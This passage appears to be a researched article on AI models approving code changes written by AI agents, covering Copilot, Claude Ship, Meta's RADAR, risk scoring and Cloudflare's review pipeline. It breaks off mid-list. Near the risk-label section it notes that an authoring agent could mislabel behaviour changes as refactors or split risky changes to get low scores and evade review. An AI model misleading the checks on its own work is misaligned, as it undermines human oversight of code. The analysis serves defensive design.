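# Language-model reviewers as the merge gate for changes written by AI agents

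## What a merge gate is and how models came to approve changes

A merge gate is the set of conditions that a proposed change to a codebase must meet before it enters the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which a team builds and releases its software. One of those conditions has usually been review and approval by someone other than the author. AI agents now write many of these changes, and during 2026 several companies began letting a language model give the approval. GitHub, the largest host of shared codebases, added the option to its Copilot assistant in September. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a similar product in November.

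How much a team loses when a model replaces a human reviewer depends on the model's accuracy and on what that reviewer was actually doing. The evidence suggests that human review falls short of how it is officially described.

### One change on its way to the main branch

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a small correction to Anthropic's own documentation that went through most of the stages. The documentation for the company's Analytics API, which programs use to fetch usage data, had confused a customer by implying that an Admin key could retrieve data for Pro and Team plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag, an agent, whether anyone was working on a fix, and the agent proposed one itself. An automated reviewer found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, Anthropic's approval tool passed the change, and it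 merged that evening. The article does not specify whether the documentation reviewer was a person.

The agent submitted its proposal as a diff, a list of lines to insert, delete or modify. According to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request, Google calls it a changelist, Facebook calls it a diff, and most open-source projects call it a patch. Here, "change" covers all of them. The author and reviewer discuss the change, and each revision goes through review again until they reach a conclusion.

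Meanwhile the platform runs the required checks, automated tests that must pass before a merge. Programmers call the system that runs them continuous integration, or CI. The agent that wrote the change can handle much of this stage alone. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, from February 2026, describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, tries to fix failed checks and, if the user has turned on auto-merge, to merge the change once every check passes.

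An approval is a recorded verdict that counts towards the gate. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, determines how many approvals a branch needs and which checks must pass. Graphite's *Setting rules and policies for GitHub pull requests* gives a typical configuration: no direct edits to the main branch, passing checks, and at least two approvals. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announced a feature that allows finer rules. An organisation can use it to require that its data platform team review every change to a database script, or that two members of the security team approve any change to the login code.

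GitHub's auto-merge function can merge a change with nobody present once it meets every requirement. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety* confirms that neither auto-merge nor a merge queue bypasses the gate. When an agent has written, tested and repaired a change, approval may be the only step left that needs a human, so it matters a great deal whose approval the settings accept.

### Commenting, blocking and approving

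A reviewing model can comment on a change, block it or approve it, but vendors' descriptions of "AI code review" often don't distinguish between these powers.

Anthropic's Code Review is a clear example of the first. According to its *Code Review* documentation as of October 2026, the tool attached findings to the relevant lines and always reported a "neutral" result, which could not block a merge. A review that crashed or timed out didn't block the merge either. A team that wanted blocking could have its own CI read the tool's count of findings by severity and fail a required check whenever there was an "Important" one. Approval is different again, because the model's verdict then counts as the reviewer's approval that branch protection requires.

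A model that can block changes adds a requirement for merging, and its typical error is to delay a sound change. When a model can approve changes, its approval can replace a person's. If the branch requires only one approval and the model's counts, no person has to open the change before it merges.

Recall is the share of real defects that a reviewer flags, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real defects. A false approval is the approval of a change that contains a serious defect. If a change has four defects and the model raises six flags, three of them correct, its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%. When a model only comments, low precision is a nuisance because authors tire of chasing false alarms, while low recall matters much less as long as a person still reads the code. Once the model can approve changes, only the automated tests can catch the defects it misses.

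### What a person's approval was for

Code review has always had purposes besides finding defects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a model-based reviewer available to 238 practitioners at one company, lists two aims of review, better software and the transfer of knowledge. A colleague who has read a change can maintain that code later, or at least knows that it exists. Approval also makes a second person accountable for the change. Auditors call this separation of duties, meaning that no one should be able to write code and put it into service without someone else seeing it.

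A model might take over the search for defects. It can also explain its findings to the author, but no one else on the team learns from this unless they read the exchange. The accountable person has no obvious replacement.

There is some evidence that human review improves code. Doğan cites two studies. McIntosh and colleagues examined three open-source projects and found that changes with low review participation were more likely to have defects after release. Thompson and Wagner examined 3,126 GitHub projects and linked wider review coverage and participation to fewer later issues and security bugs. Both studies are observational, so part of the effect may come from teams that review more also being more careful in the rest of their work.

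How closely reviewers read is harder to establish, because reading leaves no trace, so the usual substitute is to look for comments. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (ICSME 2024) sampled changes from five large projects and found that 64.7% had passed through review without a single comment. ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", and an "LGTM smell" is a sign that the review was superficial.) Because a reviewer may read a clean change closely and have nothing to add, the researchers also inspected reviews by hand. They found the smell 3.5 times more often in reviews without comments. These reviews also had more late commits, which are edits the author adds after approval and the reviewer may never have seen. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the associated issues were reopened, but that measure would miss a defect reported as a new issue.

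Graphite, which sells review software, published a similar figure from its own customers. In *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*, which covers merges since January 2023, 46% of merged changes had no comments and another 19% had fewer than three words across all their reviews. The 46% is the figure comparable to the academic result, although the 65% total looks like a replication of it. In 8.4% of merged changes, more than one person approved and none of them wrote anything.

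Developers and projects sometimes deliberately let changes through without a real review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that senior developers in industry have skipped the official process, or accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". The FreeBSD operating system project requires established contributors to seek review only for nontrivial changes, and does not define "nontrivial".

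Human oversight looks weaker in a related task, approving an agent's commands. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, users agree 97% of the time, according to Anthropic figures reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated classifier stopped 89%. Requiring a person's approval therefore does not ensure careful scrutiny. The figures do not carry over to code review, however, because approving a command in the middle of a task is a quicker and more repetitive decision than reviewing a colleague's work, and because Anthropic was testing a feature that it wanted to switch on by default.

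The fair baseline for a reviewing model is therefore human review as it happens in practice, where a knowledgeable colleague studies some changes and someone approves many others with little scrutiny. A model that does better than the average human review could still do worse than the careful review a risky change would have received.

### More changes than reviewers

Agents have strained this arrangement by producing code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify's chief architect reports that AI writes 73% of that company's changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement for its reviewer, reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year and that many changes "get skims rather than deep reads".

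Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reported a broader attempt by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, to measure the strain. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Half said the number of changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said changes had grown larger. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Review had slowed according to 38%, and sped up according to 25%.

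In the survey's best-known result, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before a merge, so many respondents must have given both answers, and for them the model's review is in addition to a person's. The 47% figure also doesn't show how often the same underlying model wrote and reviewed a change. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and a finding that human review is overwhelmed suits its business.

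The 82% figure does not fully show what that group is doing. In response to a question about how well they understand AI-generated code, 58% of respondents said that they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% thought that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system. A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags for 74% of respondents, but this can only weed out false alarms. It does not catch the defects that the model failed to flag, which are the ones that lead to false approvals. Only 22% of organisations track the defects that escape into production, so few would find out about them afterwards.

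LeadDev also asked who is responsible for the result when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it, although the scenario as described has no obvious human approver.

### From advice to approval

Automated approval is older than current models. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop GitHub Actions, its service for running scripts, from approving changes. Otherwise, a user could write a script to meet the approval requirement and merge code that no one else had reviewed. GitHub left such approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Teams also let fixed rules merge routine updates to the outside libraries their software depends on. Voss criticizes careless approval in *The Merge Is the Signature* but defends this practice,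 arguing that a minor update with passing tests is better merged at three in the morning than left for six weeks waiting for a person who would not have read it.

A rule of that kind covers a narrow class of changes that someone defined in advance. Language models extended the idea to changes that require judgment, though for a while the large vendors let their models only give advice. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement said of its reviewer, "It won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". Smaller companies let their models approve changes sooner. By June 2026, cubic's *Auto approval* documentation described a reviewing model that submitted real approvals on GitHub, with a "shadow mode" for trials and a list of sensitive files that it could never approve. By default, it did not approve changes from outside contributors to public repositories.

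Until 1 September 2026, GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, could only comment on changes. That day, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced a public preview of approvals by Copilot. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment does not count towards the number of approvals required to merge. Copilot can submit an approval that counts only if administrators switch the feature on. Days before the announcement, GitHub had extended its full automatic review to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own programming agent, and had removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

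The feature is off by default, and administrators control it at three levels. An enterprise can forbid it or let its organisations choose. An organisation can make the decision for all its repositories or selected ones, or leave it to each repository. Within a repository, administrators choose the file paths that Copilot may approve, so a team could let it approve documentation but require people to approve payment code. If anyone adds commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval and the author must request a new review. This prevents later commits from being merged under the old approval, though the safeguard depends on the quality of the new review. The announcement does not exclude changes written by Copilot's own agent.

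### What Claude Ship may approve and merge

Anthropic introduced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, eight months after saying that approval was a matter for humans. The company's reasoning, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, was that a person can easily approve every change "when people write every line", but Claude now writes most of the Claude Code team's code.

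The product has three parts. Code Review examines the change and posts findings, as before. PR Steward, in beta, edits the change. It repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other people's edits and responds to review comments, and after each round it explains what it altered and how to undo it. It cannot approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals, also in beta, approves changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores as a file in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and reserve others for a person, and it can use Code Review's findings or classifiers that the team defines in words. A merged change to the policy file can widen what Claude may approve, so changes to that file are an obvious candidate for human review.

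ITPro describes Claude Ship as deciding whether to merge a change. In the other accounts, Claude Approvals supplies only a verdict, and GitHub's settings or the developer's own rights determine whether the change merges. A developer can type `/ship` in Claude Code to have Claude open a change, review it and address the feedback, but Help Net Security reports that Claude can then merge it only if the developer's permissions and the branch rules allow it. This distinction offers little protection to a team that has automated the merge. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can reach the main branch without a person touching it if auto-merge is on and the team has a suitable policy.

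Anthropic advises most customers to start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode and only later make its verdict required for merging. It also warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Teams that want a person to approve each change can no longer rely on requiring a set number of approvals. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that GitHub can count a bot's review towards that number. It recommends assigning every file to a code owner, making sure that those owners are people, and requiring their approval specifically. The team should also have new commits cancel earlier approvals, switch off the option to bypass the rules, and keep the owners' credentials out of the agents' reach.

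## Deciding which changes a model may approve alone

If a human owner must approve every change, the team keeps its safeguard, but changes still queue for review. Risk routing is a compromise in which the team sorts changes by likely harm, lets a model approve the safest ones alone, and sends the rest to people. Copilot's administrators can do a crude version of this by file path. The web-hosting company Vercel also started from a risk framework, according to its *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Meta has published a much more detailed design called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

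Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the amount of code in each human-merged change roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### How RADAR sorts changes by author

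RADAR begins by separating changes that people wrote from changes that bots wrote. It then treats each kind of bot differently.

RADAR gives the least scrutiny to deterministic codemods, programs that make one mechanical edit across the whole codebase without using a language model, such as replacing an old function name with a new one. People vet the codemod once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without scoring or reviewing them individually. Other codemods use a language model to write each edit, so the result varies with the surrounding code, and RADAR examines every change they produce.

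A third source is RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. It works from runbooks, prewritten prompts for one type of task, such as removing dead code or moving to a new framework. At the time of the study it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions. RADAR requires each runbook to have caused no production incidents over the previous 60 days, to have low rates of reverts and of rejection by human reviewers, and to have merged a minimum number of changes. Daily caps limit how many changes each runbook can merge, from 10 for a cautious start to 2,000 for one with a good record. A denylist permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, including "test", so that agents don't rewrite the tests unsupervised.

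The minimum number of merged changes matters a lot, but Adams and colleagues don't give it. If a runbook has merged 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes). A runbook capped at 10 changes a day can merge at most 600 in 60 days, which lowers that limit only to 0.5%. The record also becomes less informative once a runbook qualifies, because people stop reviewing most of its changes and so stop rejecting the bad ones.

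For a change written by a person, RADAR checks whether the author qualifies instead. Software engineers, their managers, data engineers and data scientists qualify, as does anyone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year. Interns need 60 days of employment. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, the roster of people who respond when a service breaks. RADAR then checks that the change is finished, that nobody has already rejected it, that its automated tests are in an acceptable state and that it involves no files or phrases on a forbidden list.

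RADAR sends a change to a person, regardless of who wrote it, if it touches open-source code, needs additional reviews or falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a US law on companies' financial controls.

A bot's change that passes every check can merge without any human review, while a person's change goes through two steps. Passing the first, RADAR Verification, lets the author merge immediately, but a colleague still reviews the change afterwards. The second, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria and can waive that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

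| Source of the change | What Meta vets in advance | Risk threshold | Does a model read each change? | Human review after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The codemod itself | None | No | None |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Its configuration | P20 | Yes | None |
| RACER runbook | Its 60-day record | P50 if on an allowlist, otherwise P20 | Yes | None |
| Person | The author's role and experience | P5 by default | Yes | After the merge, or none with RADAR Approval |

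### The Diff Risk Score

The thresholds in the table refer to the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta built it on a fine-tuned version of Llama, its own language model. It first used the score to relax code freezes, which are periods, such as the holiday shopping season, when some teams stopped merging. During one major event in 2024, the score let developers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and Meta says the impact on production was minimal. Meta now uses the score for about 20 purposes.

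RADAR ranks changes by score. P5 admits the lowest-scoring 5%, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest 50%. The default is therefore much stricter for people than for bots. This is reasonable because a runbook does one narrow job and has a track record of doing it, while an engineer's next change could be almost anything.

Some dangerous changes score below the line. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), by researchers at Meta, tested early versions of the score on past changes that had caused severe incidents. A simple regression model caught 18.7% of them when it held back the riskiest 5% of all changes, 27.9% at 10% and 84.6% at 50%. Language models caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many, or about 26%, 42% and 89%. Adams and colleagues later give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, so the score has probably improved.

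In the 2024 figures, though, about 11% of the changes that caused severe incidents were in the safer half, so a P50 threshold would have let them through to the next check.

### The model review and the delay

In the next check, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into "safe" or "risk" categories. The safe list includes dead code removal, formatting, added tests, extra logging and refactoring (reorganising code without altering its behaviour). The risk signals include logic errors, security holes, slower performance, substantial restructuring and high complexity. RADAR accepts the change only if the model finds no risk signal, places every edit in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Otherwise, RADAR sends the change to a person.

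Two details make these criteria less strict than they appear. Adams and colleagues also write that the model can pass functional changes, meaning changes to what the software does, if it judges them correct and low in risk, which is hard to reconcile with a list of mostly edits that don't change behaviour. They also don't report how often a verdict with a confidence of 8 is right, so the number is best read as a setting Meta can tighten, not as an 80% probability.

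Each part of Meta can also choose its own thresholds. One large organisation, which the paper calls OrgA, has relaxed the risk-score threshold for bots so far that it effectively doesn't filter their changes, leaving that to the model review. The layers are meant to back each other up, but OrgA has given up one of them for bots, which produce the most code.

After approval, a bot's change waits for a configurable delay before it merges. A person can reject it during the delay, but nobody is required to review it.

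### RADAR's results

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, at up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. It was approving 60.31% of eligible changes. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Their median time from publication to closing was "over 330%" lower than for changes that people reviewed, and their median time waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

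The volume figures show that a company can run such a gate at scale. The safety figures are much harder to interpret, mainly because RADAR sends risky changes to human reviewers, which puts those changes in the comparison group. If, as in the 2024 study, the riskier half of changes accounts for 89% of severe incidents, its incident rate is about eight times that of the safer half before any model has reviewed any code. RADAR's other filters presumably widen the gap further, since deleting dead code is safer than rewriting a payment system no matter who reviews it. Adams and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test to both ratios, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not correct for selection. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. A fair test would send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve.

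Adams and colleagues also use a problematic denominator. They divide reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR *reviewed*, but only merged changes can be reverted or cause incidents, and RADAR merged just 62% of those it reviewed. Some of the others may have merged later with a person's approval, and some may never have merged. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from changes RADAR merged itself, and the comparison rates count only merged changes. RADAR's revert rate would then be about 54% of the comparison rate instead of 33%, and its incident rate about 1/31 instead of 1/50. These would still be good results if there were no selection problem.

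Meta also claims that it relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50 without making the system less safe, but the evidence for this is weak. Adams and colleagues give the approve rate after the change but not before it, so readers can't tell how many extra approvals the looser threshold produced. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes together, so they might not show an increase in incidents after the threshold moved.

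The "over 330%" figure can't be literal, because time can't fall by more than 100%. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower. It could also mean 3.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's time about 70% lower. Simple changes tend to close quickly, so some of the reduction may reflect the kind of change that RADAR handles.

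The results also don't separate changes by source, and deterministic codemods skip the model review. A reader therefore can't tell how well the model did on changes written by agents, the case that matters most when one model checks another's changes.

### When skipping the human reviewer pays

A team that routes by risk needs some standard for "safe enough", and comparing expected costs gives one. Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious defect, r the share of such defects that a human reviewer would catch, L the loss if a defect escapes and H the cost of the human review. On average the review prevents a loss of p × r × L, so the team saves money by skipping it when

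p × r × L < H

Suppose that a review costs $50, an escaped defect costs $10,000 and a human would catch half of the defects. If p is the probability that a change contains a defect, the review prevents an expected loss of p × $5,000, and skipping it makes sense only if p is below 1%. If an escaped defect would cost $1 million, p has to be below 0.01%, or one change in 10,000. A documentation error that costs $80 to fix never justifies a $50 review, even if the error is certain to be there, because the human would catch it only half the time.

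The values of p and r should describe only the defects that the tests and the model miss, because a human reviewer, however skilled, adds nothing by repeating the model's findings. Adams and colleagues seem to say, in an awkwardly worded footnote, that experts examined every production incident linked to RADAR and judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. That would put r close to zero for these incidents, and the rule would then favour skipping human review almost regardless of the loss. But they don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts decided, and the footnote doesn't cover the defects that led to reverts. I would put little weight on this evidence without those details.

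A percentile threshold also doesn't correspond to a fixed value of p. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes a serious incident. With the accuracy of the 2024 language models, the rate in the safer half of changes would be about 0.022%, and a $50 review that catches half of the defects would pay for itself only if an incident cost more than about $446,000. If one change in 100 caused an incident, the break-even loss would be about $45,000, but the threshold would still be P50. A team whose agents start writing worse code could therefore take on ten times the risk without changing its threshold.

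H includes the delay to everything else in the reviewer's queue, so it rises as agents produce more changes. As H rises, the rule allows riskier changes to skip human review, even though the code is no safer.

The calculation also treats each change as independent, but a faulty runbook can repeat one mistake in every change it makes. Daily caps limit the resulting loss, though a cap of 2,000 changes allows many repetitions before anyone notices. The calculation leaves out the knowledge that reviewers gain from reading each other's code. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of this knowledge acceptable for now, because the changes that RADAR handles differ from the ones people typically review, but they expect that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more.

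### GreenLight and trust in the author

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, has adapted RADAR to a project where anyone can propose a change. In its May 2026 guidelines on AI coding, PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to build an open-source version that would approve only changes by maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files. This version, GreenLight, was approving maintainers' own changes by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

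This is a cautious start, because PyTorch already trusts these people to judge other contributors' changes to the same files. GreenLight only removes the need for someone else to review their own changes, and changes from outside this group still need a human reviewer. PyTorch says it wants to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering its standards. As of May, it did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository, and its guidelines expect a person to read every line when AI takes the place of a human programmer.

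The arrangement depends on maintainers following that last rule. GreenLight relies on trust in the maintainer, but an agent may have written the code, and LeadDev's survey suggests that many engineers don't fully understand such code. If a maintainer skims an agent's change and GreenLight approves it, no person has read it properly. RADAR has the same weakness on its path for human authors, and Adams and colleagues note that AI assistance makes it harder to separate human-authored changes from AI-authored ones.

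### The Claude Code team's core and outer layers

Anthropic's Claude Code team decides whether a human must review a change based on how important the code is. Team member Cat Wu said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that a human code owner always reviews critical changes to the core of the product. The system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model, for example, has such an owner. For many changes to the "outer layers", the team's reviewing model does the whole review.

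The team took more than six months to reach this point. Humans reviewed every change at first, and the team exempted particular files once it found that the model was "catching 100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set and checks that later versions of the reviewer still catch it. This is a sensible way to build trust, although the 100% figure leaves out any defect that both the model and the human reviewers missed, unless it later caused trouble.

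By October the team had a more detailed system. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's own account, describes a classifier that puts each change into one of three tiers:

- Low-risk changes need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Examples are documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a flag, a switch that keeps new code turned off until the team is ready.
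- Medium-risk changes need one person. This tier covers ordinary product changes as well as sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts.
- High-risk changes need two people.

A second classifier can call for a person even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some files always need one.

Feature flags reduce L because the team can turn off a faulty feature without releasing a new version. It may therefore be reasonable to let a model alone approve a change behind a flag, even if the change is as likely as any other to contain a defect. Changes in the highest tier, by contrast, need more human review than a standard rule of one approval would require.

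*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) gives the team's goal as the "minimum amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". With this goal, the team doesn't have to guess L, the loss from an escaped defect, but a rare and very damaging kind of failure might not show up in those rates for a long time.

### When the risk label is wrong

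If a label understates the risk of a change, risk routing lets the change skip human review, whereas in an ordinary review queue the reviewer might only be less careful. Of 1,000 changes that would each cause a severe incident, the score would place about 112 in the safer half, based on the 2024 figures. If the reviewing model caught half of those, the other 56 would merge without a person having read them. This estimate assumes that the two checks fail independently. The reviewing model may tend to miss the same small, tidy changes that the risk model scores as safe, in which case more than 56 would merge.

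Some dangerous changes look routine. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) examines a large, unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. The few that cause severe incidents do so through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or misconfiguration. A simple one-line edit to a timeout can bring down a service that depends on the old value, even if the edit touches no sensitive file. Labels based on file paths are especially likely to miss such changes, because code in an outer layer can set a value that the core relies on.

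The label can also rest on poor information. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a regulated company that scores planned changes from 0 to 100 and treats anything up to 33 as low risk. The score partly depends on what staff write in the change ticket, so a careless description can produce a low score. *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source risk score for teams outside Meta, could have a similar problem because it uses the commit message (the author's summary of the change) along with the code and measures such as size. An authoring agent often writes that message itself. If it describes a change in behaviour as a "refactor", it gives misleading evidence to the system that decides who will check its work. RADAR's model review offers some protection because it classifies the code as well as the description.

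Older risk models rely heavily on the size of a change and the number of files it touches, so an agent that splits one risky change into ten small ones could get ten low scores. The agent might do this without intending to deceive, since programmers generally encourage small changes.

*Auto-approve PRs*, the documentation for the commercial reviewing tool Greptile, says that customers can cap the risk level the tool may approve and define what each level means. Two teams could therefore both say that a model approves only "low-risk" changes and mean very different things. Greptile requires a clean 5/5 review in every case and recommends using automatic approval only for low-risk changes.

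A team can measure its labelling errors by sending a random sample of "low-risk" changes to careful human reviewers. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day and an approve rate of about 60%, a 1% sample would be 150 changes a day, costing $7,500 at $50 per review. If the reviewers found no serious defects in 3,000 changes, the team could be fairly confident that reviewers would find serious defects in fewer than 0.1% of all such changes. If reviewers catch only half of the serious defects, the limit on the true rate is about 0.2%. That would be low enough to skip human review when an escaped defect costs $10,000, but not when it costs $1 million.

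## How a reviewing model turns a change into a verdict

When a model reviews a change alone, the verdict depends on what it sees, how it searches for defects and which findings are kept for the final decision. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives an unusually detailed account of one review pipeline. The system reviews changes on GitLab, a hosting platform similar to GitHub, and can approve or block them. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, at least with current models, so the company's figures don't describe a codebase without human reviewers.

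### What the model gets to see

The simplest method is to give a model the diff and ask it to find bugs. Cloudflare tried this and got vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. A diff shows which lines changed, but often not how the rest of the program depends on them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. The paper doesn't separate the effect of reading the repository from that of running code.

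Cloudflare's system receives the author's description, the discussion, its own earlier findings, the team's instructions and a separate diff for each changed file. Its reviewers can also open other files and search the codebase. Before they start, a filter removes generated files, copied third-party code and lock files, which record the exact versions of outside libraries. The filter keeps database migrations because they can alter live data, even though tools often label them as generated. Removing lock files gives the reviewers less to read, but a team then needs another check on changes to library versions.

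Giving the model more context helps only up to a point. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,438 review cases in Go and measured how often at least one comment led to the same edit as the final human revision. This happened in 17.2% of cases when the model reported only the most important issue and in 21.8% when it listed every issue. Adding the surrounding function and similar code from other files in the change raised the rate to 25.6%, but adding definitions and uses from across the codebase gave no further gain. A pass without added context found some issues that the pass with it had missed, and combining the two lists raised the rate to 28.0%.

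Human reviewers' comments scored only 36.1% on this measure, so the gap between model and human is smaller than it first appears. Some of the improvement came from making more comments, as the average rose from one to 7.2. Pruning the lists to an average of 3.1 comments kept nearly all of the benefit.

### Searching with specialists

Cloudflare decides how many agents to use mainly by the size of the change. If a change touches no more than 20 files, it gets one general reviewer and a coordinator for up to 10 lines, or four agents in total for up to 100 lines. Anything larger gets the full set, as does any change to a file whose path suggests a connection to security. A one-line edit to a timeout can bring down a service, but it would usually get the lightest review.

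The full set of up to seven specialists covers security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with Cloudflare's engineering standards, and the upkeep of AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents. Each specialist's prompt lists what to flag and what to ignore. The security reviewer flags problems such as exposed passwords and ways around a login, but ignores risks that require unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found the instructions about what to ignore especially valuable because they prevent a flood of speculative warnings. But these instructions also make the reviewer more likely to dismiss a real defect that depends on a rare combination of events.

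*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) separates three ways in which a reviewing agent can miss a defect. The agent may never open the relevant file, it may open the file but not discuss it, or it may discuss the file but get the diagnosis wrong. Specialisation should help most with the second problem, since a reviewer with one concern is less likely to focus only on other files. Specialisation helps less with a wrong diagnosis, which depends more on the underlying model.

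The measured benefits of combining specialist agents are mixed. In *MultiVer* (2026), a security agent alone flagged 65.7% of vulnerable Python samples, while a group of specialists flagged 82.7%. But the group also flagged 85.0% of the samples with the vulnerability already fixed, so its flags were almost useless for telling vulnerable code from fixed code.

In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), the average score rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with four, largely because larger groups were more likely to include the correctness agent. That agent scored 75.9% alone, while the other three scored about 17% to 21% each, so the rise in the average is not strong support for using specialists. The best pair, correctness and performance, scored 79.3%, but the test had only 99 samples and the differences among the top scores are small.

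More copies of the same reviewer may not help either. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the final code solved 77% of a set of programming problems with one reviewer and 75% with two, a difference within the noise. A fair test of specialisation would compare the specialists with a single agent given all their instructions, as *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) does for an existing multi-agent system. Cloudflare hasn't published such a comparison for its system.

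### What the coordinator can lose

The specialists send their findings to a coordinator, which runs on a more capable model for all but the smallest changes. It merges duplicates, moves findings to the right category and drops those it classes as speculative, trivial or false. It can read the code to settle uncertain cases. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Code Review also has agents look for different classes of issue, and a verification step checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour before the system ranks them.

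Unfiltered reviewers produce so many false alarms that filtering is necessary, but filtering can also discard real defects. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models at a company as filters for warnings from conventional analysis tools. The best method was 93% to 94% accurate, but its recall fell short of the 90% the company expected. Losses also compound across stages, so if specialists find 80% of serious defects and the coordinator keeps 90% of those, the pipeline reports 72%.

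A coordinator can let a defect through without deleting the finding. If it merges findings about two different problems on the same line, the author may fix only one. If it downgrades a critical finding to a warning, the defect stays in the report but may no longer block the change. Cloudflare doesn't say how many findings its coordinator drops or downgrades. A team could log these and have people examine a sample.

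How much to filter depends on who reviews the change afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall because developers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a reviewer should report a finding only if

P × S > V + (1 − P) × F

where P is the chance that the finding is correct, S the cost it would save, V the cost of having a person check it and F the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that P is 1%, a check costs $50, a false alarm does another $20 of damage and an escaped defect costs $10,000. If a later human reviewer would catch half of such defects, the finding saves $5,000 when it is correct. Its expected benefit is $50 and its expected cost about $70, so the model should stay silent. Without the later reviewer, the expected benefit doubles to $100 and the model should report it. A team that turns an advisory reviewer into an approving one should therefore make it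 less selective.

### From findings to a decision

Cloudflare's specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A critical finding means that the change will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. The coordinator then applies these rules:

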